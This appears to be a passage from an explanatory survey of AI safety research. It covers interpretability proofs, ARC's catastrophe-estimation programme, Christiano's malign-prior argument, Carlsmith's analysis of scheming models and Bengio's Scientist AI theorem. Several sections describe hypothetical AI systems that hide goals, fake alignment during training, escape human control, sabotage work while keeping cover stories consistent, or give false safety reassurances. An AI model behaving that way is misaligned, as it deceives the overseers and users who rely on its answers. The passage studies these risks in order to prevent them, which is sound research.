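The guarantees fall so quickly because of small errors that nobody can explain. The networks' preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying four weight matrices, and the product is very nearly rank one, with a main component about 620 times larger than the next. When the team approximated the product directly, the error was small. Approximating each of the four matrices separately would have saved work. But when the team did this and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

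Adding random numbers has a similar effect. If 10,000 errors are each plus or minus one, their total could be as large as 10,000, but if they are independent it will typically be about 100. A proof has to allow for 10,000 unless it can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why they do. Finding the total would then require carrying out the whole multiplication, which the proof was meant to avoid.

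The networks in these experiments had one layer and lacked the blocks of ordinary neurons found in most transformers. Larger networks have many more layers in which errors can accumulate, which is a serious obstacle.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later proofs have given useful guarantees for somewhat harder cases, including networks that do modular addition (addition on a clock face) and other algebraic operations. More detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. People wrote these proofs by hand, which the paper describes as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. It suggests building the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once.

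Other work proves less, but about more realistic networks. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that can prove that a particular piece of text "overwhelms" a transformer, so that nothing added after it, up to a certain length, changes the output. The paper tests the algorithm on a one-layer transformer that includes ordinary neurons. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from something a researcher has observed on one input, such as which tokens a transformer attends to most, and certifies that it holds for all sufficiently small changes to that input. The method doesn't have to account for every possible input, but a researcher has to repeat the process to learn what the network does on inputs outside that range.

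### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case proofs and instead estimating what the noise will typically do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made this its main programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, describes the aim as calculating from a network's weights how often it will do something catastrophic, then training it until the estimate is acceptably low.

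Testing alone is a poor way to measure very rare failures. To be 95% confident that a network fails less than once in a billion uses, someone would need to run about three billion tests without a failure. ARC wants an estimator that examines the network's weights and does at least as well as testing for the same amount of computation.

A single ReLU shows how this could work. If its input follows a standard bell curve, one can calculate that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by sampling takes about 340,000 random inputs to reduce the typical error to 0.001. ARC has an algorithm that extends the calculation to networks with many layers. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out the average, spread and finer statistics of the values in each layer from those in the layer before. ARC reports that, for networks with random weights,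 the algorithm is on average more efficient than sampling.

ARC does not allow its estimators to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose we want to know what fraction of numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If 60 of the 100 numbers we check do, a sampler estimates 60%. ARC's kind of estimator might start from a general argument that the answer is about half, then correct the estimate only for the 100 numbers checked, which barely changes it. This way of treating evidence makes sense for a network whose training has rewarded it for behaving well whenever it is observed, though it looks strange at first.

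The estimator can still be badly wrong if its general argument is wrong, as it may be for trained networks, which are not random. ARC answers that whenever an estimate fails, there must be a structural reason, which could be supplied to the estimator as advice. For example, training might make two neurons cancel out, and an estimator that treats them as independent would need this fact as advice.

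The researcher's best guess is that this advice should be a form of compression. Kolmogorov complexity alone isn't enough, because a random string has very high complexity but no structure worth knowing about. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the bits that describe a pattern, not those that look random. His example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. A short program containing the rules, the learning method and a random seed could recreate the whole network. But the program would have to repeat the training, so perhaps the estimator also needs a series of longer programs that run faster.

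Cryptography gives another reason to doubt that the finished weights are enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, studying them would not help. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

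Most of this work remains to be done. The researcher writes about finding structure and turning it into advice that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot, which follow no known formula. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current methods for studying networks from the inside are good enough for the most serious safety problems.

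### Whether anyone has to read the explanation

ARC's plan doesn't require a person to understand the advice, which could be millions of bits long provided it made the estimate more accurate. Compact proofs don't need a human reader either, since a computer does the calculation and people only have to be convinced of the general theorem. In both cases simplicity reduces the work of checking, which is one of its benefits according to the third view.

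Gross and colleagues found that their shorter proofs also reflected more understanding of the networks, but they measured understanding by counting the numbers left unexplained. They did not test whether anyone could predict a network better after studying a proof, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. A person had also worked out how these networks find the largest number before writing the proofs. A program that searched for the shortest proof by itself could use regularities that no person would recognise.

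An unreadable explanation can still be useful if we know exactly what we want to check. "Gives the largest of the four numbers" is easy to state precisely. But to check that a network "does nothing catastrophic", somebody has to write a mathematical rule that scores its outputs or their effects on the world, and an estimator will miss any problem the rule doesn't cover. A person reading an explanation might notice such a problem. The ARC researcher thinks the most neglected part of the programme is deciding what to aim for.

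## Whether a simplicity prior favours honest models without hidden goals

If training made hidden goals very unlikely, nobody would have to search a model for them. The designers of Scientist AI expect their simplicity prior to help make such goals less likely, because a theory with a secret aim has to describe the aim as well as explain the data.

### Two penalties for a hidden goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers a theory that predicts the data but also contains instructions, such as to understate the risks of a plan. It gives two reasons why such a theory should be less probable than one without instructions. First, the instructions make the theory longer. Under the 2^−L rule, ten extra bits divide its prior by 1,024, and an elaborate aim would probably need many more than ten. Second, the inference machine has limited computation, so whatever it uses to work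 out a long-term plan is unavailable for predicting the data, which lowers the theory's likelihood.

Both penalties are in bits, so we can add them. Suppose the goal adds ten bits to a theory and worsens its predictions by an average of 0.01 bits per observation. After 1,000 observations, the worse predictions have added another ten bits to the penalty, and the odds against the theory are 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one.

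This assumes that the two theories are otherwise the same length. If the goal-directed theory is shorter elsewhere, we have to subtract the bits it saves:

| Bits added by the goal | Bits lost through worse predictions | Bits saved elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | plain theory ahead, 1,024 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | plain theory ahead, about a million to 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | goal-directed theory ahead, 32 to 1 |
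| 200 | 10 | 300 | goal-directed theory ahead, about 10²⁷ to 1 |

The penalty for worse predictions is also easy to avoid. A theory could predict as well as its rival until a certain date and mislead people only afterwards, so no earlier data would count against it. Or it could mislead people only where several answers are equally accurate. If publishing the forecast "this bank will fail" makes customers withdraw their money, either that forecast or its opposite could come true, depending on which is published. To avoid this, the designers ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

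The length penalty is also limited because it applies only to theories. A goal hidden in the weights of the inference machine would add nothing to any theory's length, so only the extra computation it needed would count against it. And a good theory of the world has to describe people who plan and deceive anyway, so changing such an agent's aim may take only a few more bits, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal of what Ann wants. The designers say the problem needs more research.

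### How a theory with agents in it could be shorter

In 2016, Paul Christiano described how a theory containing agents could save many bits. His argument concerns the universal prior, which weights every program in a fixed language by 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits.

Suppose we use this prior to predict the images from one camera. An honest program simulates the laws of physics and then specifies where in the universe the images come from. The laws may be short, but picking out one camera on one planet from all the places a camera could be takes many bits, say 300.

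Another program simulates a different universe, with equally simple laws, for an extremely long time. Intelligent life may eventually appear there without making the program longer, because the program contains only the laws and the starting state. Christiano expects that a very small program could simulate a universe in which life is possible.

Some inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions, and that their universe is one of the programs in it. They could influence those decisions by controlling what their program outputs. A short program has to read its output from somewhere that is easy to specify. For example, in a cellular automaton that starts with a single 1, it might read the cell where the 1 was. The inhabitants could take control of such places and write predictions there.

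They would also have to choose whose data to predict. By simulating other civilisations, they could look for cases in which somebody is about to base an important decision on the prior. If there are 2⁵⁰ such cases and they divide their effort equally, ours gets a share of 2^−50, which costs 50 bits. The program also has to specify where it reads its output, and there is only some chance that the inhabitants attempt any of this. Christiano points out that a chance of one in a thousand costs just ten bits. If these items cost 50 bits together, the total is 100, compared with 300 for the honest program. (Apart from the ten bits, these figures are invented.)

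The inhabitants would predict the camera correctly for a while, and their program would keep its 200-bit lead. Then, when an important decision depended on the next prediction, they could give a false one.

The honest program could use the same shortcut and search for "the camera on which someone is basing an important decision", but its code would have to define "important decision". The inhabitants can work out what is important by reasoning, and a prior that counts only program length does not penalise the computation this takes.

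### Replies to Christiano

One critic replied online that the inhabitants could not carry out this plan because they would never see the output. In the critic's version of the prior, a program works in one part of its memory and writes its output to another, which it cannot read back. Nothing in their universe would show the inhabitants which events affect the output. For every program that writes a 1 when some event happens, an equally long one writes a 0 instead. The inhabitants could infer only that, if somebody is still running their program, its output must have matched the data so far, so their safest policy would be to carry on as usual.

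Defenders of the argument answer that the inhabitants could do better than chance by using many simple places at once. If there were a thousand equally simple ways to read the output, a guess would be right one time in a thousand, which would use up ten of the hundreds of bits saved. The critic expects the output to depend instead on complicated features of the universe, which would be much harder to guess and take more resources to control. The dispute is about how many bits the guesses use up, and neither side has a firm figure.

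Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes another objection, which he used to accept but has partly changed his mind about. The objection is that if the universal prior is a correct way to reason, and it takes seriously the possibility of being in a simulation that someone will manipulate, then people should too. Following its predictions would be good reasoning, not falling for an attack.

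A story in David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) suggests a gap in this objection, because an AI that reasons correctly about its own situation could still give people bad advice about theirs. In the story, an AI adviser lets aliens take over a planet because it believes it is in a simulation whose creators want to influence AI advisers. A poor farmer on the planet asks why anybody would simulate his life in such detail for that purpose. The adviser and the farmer could both be reasoning well, because the creators have a reason to simulate the adviser but not the farmer.

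The most practical reply is based on limited computation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to control it. Using the prior means running every program, yet the inhabitants would have to anticipate the result from inside one of them. A commenter on the post answered that there are nearly always faster and slower ways to solve the same problem, so the inhabitants only need a method that is faster than the search that contains them. For instance, a good chess player can often guess which move an exhaustive search would choose without doing the search.

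One remedy is to include only programs below a fixed length and running time. A commenter on Wyeth's post notes that the resulting predictions still have a guarantee. Over all the data, they do worse than any program within the limits by at most that program's length in bits. The time limit would exclude programs that simulate a universe for billions of years, but not a faster program that contains a planner. The guarantee also allows some lies. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the predictions can be up to 1,000 bits worse in total, and a false assurance that gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand adds only about ten bits.

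Others argue that a time limit does not address the problem, because a capable AI could conclude, without running any simulation itself, that somebody has a strong incentive to simulate it. Carlsmith doubts that arguments about unlimited searches over programs deserve much weight, if any.

Scientist AI already has something like a time limit, because its network underestimates the likelihood of theories that take too much computation to use. A theory that simulates an entire universe therefore seems unlikely to do well in such a system. But Christiano's more general point still holds. A prior based only on program length can favour a program that works out what to output over one that describes the world directly.

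### Models that pretend to share their trainers' aims

Developers of current AI systems train neural networks instead of searching through programs. A network that acquires an unintended goal in training might hide it. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it pretends to be aligned during training in order to get power later. He asks whether a preference for simplicity would make schemers more likely.

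The argument that a simplicity prior would favour schemers over honest models starts from the number of goals that can motivate scheming. A model that really has the intended goal must have that specific goal, such as being helpful and honest. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour now could help it get more gold, paperclips or hydrogen later. Some of these many goals are probably simpler than being helpful and honest, so training that favours simple goals would be more likely to produce a model with one of them.

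This does not contradict the Scientist AI argument, which compares a theory that has a goal with one that has none. Carlsmith compares models that all have goals.

He estimates that the saving is very small. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up no more than about a million parameters. Even if the schemer's goal took only one parameter, the saving would be at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

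A simpler goal should save a model very few parameters, because a schemer has to understand honesty in order to fake it. So all these models contain the concept, and differ only in the parameters needed to turn a concept into a goal. Fifty bits can pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs more mental capacity to pursue it than to pursue pleasure.

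A strong preference for simple goals would also have odd results. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model that had learned to collect gold coins might end up with that goal, even though hydrogen had played no part in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. Goals that matter during training may be easier for a model to acquire, but that would favour the intended goal as well. He also notes that a common reason for preferring simplicity, that real-world patterns tend to be simple, does not carry over to goals, because there is no correct goal for a model to discover unless some form of moral realism is true.

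Scheming has a disadvantage too, because it takes extra reasoning. The model has to work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later. It also has to keep checking whether it could escape human control, while people may be setting traps for it. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to keep its cover stories consistent.

In his report on scheming, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the network needs ten of those steps to decide to behave well, scheming uses about 0.1% of its computation. The simpler goal that scheming allows saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters, a share a thousand times smaller.

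These percentages measure different resources, and one percent of a network's computation may not be equivalent to one percent of its parameters. A model with some form of memory could also make the decision once and store it. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy. His best guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, but he thinks that both could be too small to matter given the noise in training. Developers could increase the disadvantage of the extra reasoning by limiting computation, though a strict limit would also make the model less capable.

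Carlsmith considers one further disadvantage of scheming, which is that a schemer might perform its task less well than a model that cares about the task directly. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one who loves stacking bricks and one who is saving up to make paperclips. The first will probably be better at it. Carlsmith puts little weight on this argument. He gives more weight to the fact that training could produce a schemer in many different ways, which is a reason for concern even if simplicity makes no difference.

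### What people would say and what is true

A model can also mislead people without having any goal. Suppose a network has learned from laboratory data that a drug harms people with a rare gene, and no doctor knows this. Its developers train it to answer questions, using doctors' answers as examples. The network could learn to report what its own data imply, or it could learn to predict what a doctor would say. The two methods differ only where the doctors are wrong, which is where people most need the network's help. Christiano and colleagues set out this problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, in 2021.

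A simplicity prior may favour a network that predicts what doctors would say over one that reports what it has learned. To report what it has learned, the network has to translate its internal representation of drugs and genes into English, and the translation gets longer as its concepts become less like ours. Predicting a doctor's answer requires a model of what doctors say, which a network trained on a large body of text already has. If the translation takes 5,000 bits and a reference to the existing model of doctors takes 50, predicting the doctors is simpler by 4,950 bits. Training on more questions that doctors answer correctly would not change this, and training on questions they answer wrongly would make it worse, because it would penalise true answers.

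For a network that knew nothing about doctors, answering honestly could be simpler than predicting what a doctor would say, since it would have to represent doctors' knowledge and mistakes from scratch to make that prediction. A penalty on computation might also favour honesty, because working out what a doctor would conclude takes time. But a superficial answer that satisfies people can be quicker to find than a correct one.

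Scientist AI's designers answer this by distinguishing "a doctor wrote that the drug is safe" from "the drug is safe". Suppose the drug is safe with probability 0.5, and a doctor would call it safe with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.6 if it isn't. The probability that the doctor calls it safe is then 0.75. If the doctor does call it safe, the probability that it is safe is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. A system that distinguishes the two statements can give both probabilities.

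To learn the 0.9 and the 0.6, the system still needs measurements and other records that depend on whether a drug is safe. If the data contained only one doctor's verdict on each drug, 0.75 in both cases would fit just as well, and the verdicts would then be unrelated to safety.

In the 2026 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on the Explainer's intermediate statements, because training penalises the Predictor for giving them inconsistent probabilities. A false reassurance would therefore need a chain of false but consistent probabilities. They accept that this check would miss beliefs the network never expresses, and that some process inside the network might produce sensible explanations most of the time and still distort its answers about safety. To address this, they argue that training would very rarely produce such a network.

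### A limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

That argument does not depend on how many bits it takes to describe a hidden goal. It applies to a Predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise those odds by more than a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place.

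A dangerous Predictor has to underestimate the harm, or the guardrail would stop it. The paper considers only harms that require many such underestimates, or very large ones. If a disaster required 100 underestimates, each with an independent probability of one half, all 100 would occur about once in 10³⁰ cases. But errors in a real network often have a common cause, and one mistake about a poison could produce all 100.

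The theorem groups possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. Before training, when the network is still random, some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous. Let R be the largest of these fractions, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the fraction in any band. Then at every step of training,

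probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem holds because, after any amount of training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the theorem guarantees nothing. It does not give a value for either number, so the safety case depends on separate arguments that both are small.

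The argument about C is that training does not depend on the consequences of predictions. Training must not reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, and developers must not choose between saved versions on that basis. The Predictor can still learn to predict the effects of its own answers, but it learns this from a fixed set of data. Without a signal about consequences, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. A company would reintroduce such a signal if it kept retraining its system and always released the version whose advice had pleased customers most.

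Bengio and colleagues make this condition precise with a symmetry. For example, a number might go up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's published forecast. If up and down are otherwise alike, a Predictor that fully satisfies the condition cannot steer the number to +5 from both above and below, because it would have to push equally hard toward −5 in the mirror-image cases. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. They require this symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

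R is harder to judge. Nearly all random networks predict badly, so sampling them would reveal little about how many of the rare good predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous ones are rare because a given harm depends on only a tiny fraction of possible questions. Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to produce a schemer, which is a reason to expect more dangerous models. The two arguments may be compatible, because his models are rewarded for their behaviour and the Predictor is not, but neither includes a count.

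The paper's Predictor is trained from scratch, not adapted from an existing language model, which may have picked up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating text. Adapting such a model, as Bengio plans to do in some of the first demonstrations, could show whether the new training makes it safer, but it would not show that R is small for a network trained from scratch.

The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or questions designed to trick the system. Nor does it cover agents that use the Predictor as a component, or several Predictors that interact. People also have to specify the harm in advance, and Bengio and colleagues say that writing a specification that can withstand strong optimisation might by itself amount to solving the alignment problem.

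Simplicity plays a smaller role in this argument than in the double penalty. A prior that favours short causal models still helps determine the ideal answers that training aims for, and the paper relies on compression to keep statements close to their ordinary meanings. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that such a prior gives only a small share of its probability to mechanisms that could sustain a difficult harmful plan. But R and C describe networks before and during training, and neither includes the length of a theory.

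The theorem does not answer Christiano, because his argument is about the ideal answers themselves. The paper uses the ideal Bayesian probabilities to decide which Predictors are dangerous, and it assumes that a Predictor that matched them exactly would be safe behind the guardrail. If programs with manipulative inhabitants made up a large part of the posterior, better training would bring the Predictor's answers closer to the ones those inhabitants wanted, and the paper's definition might still classify it as safe.
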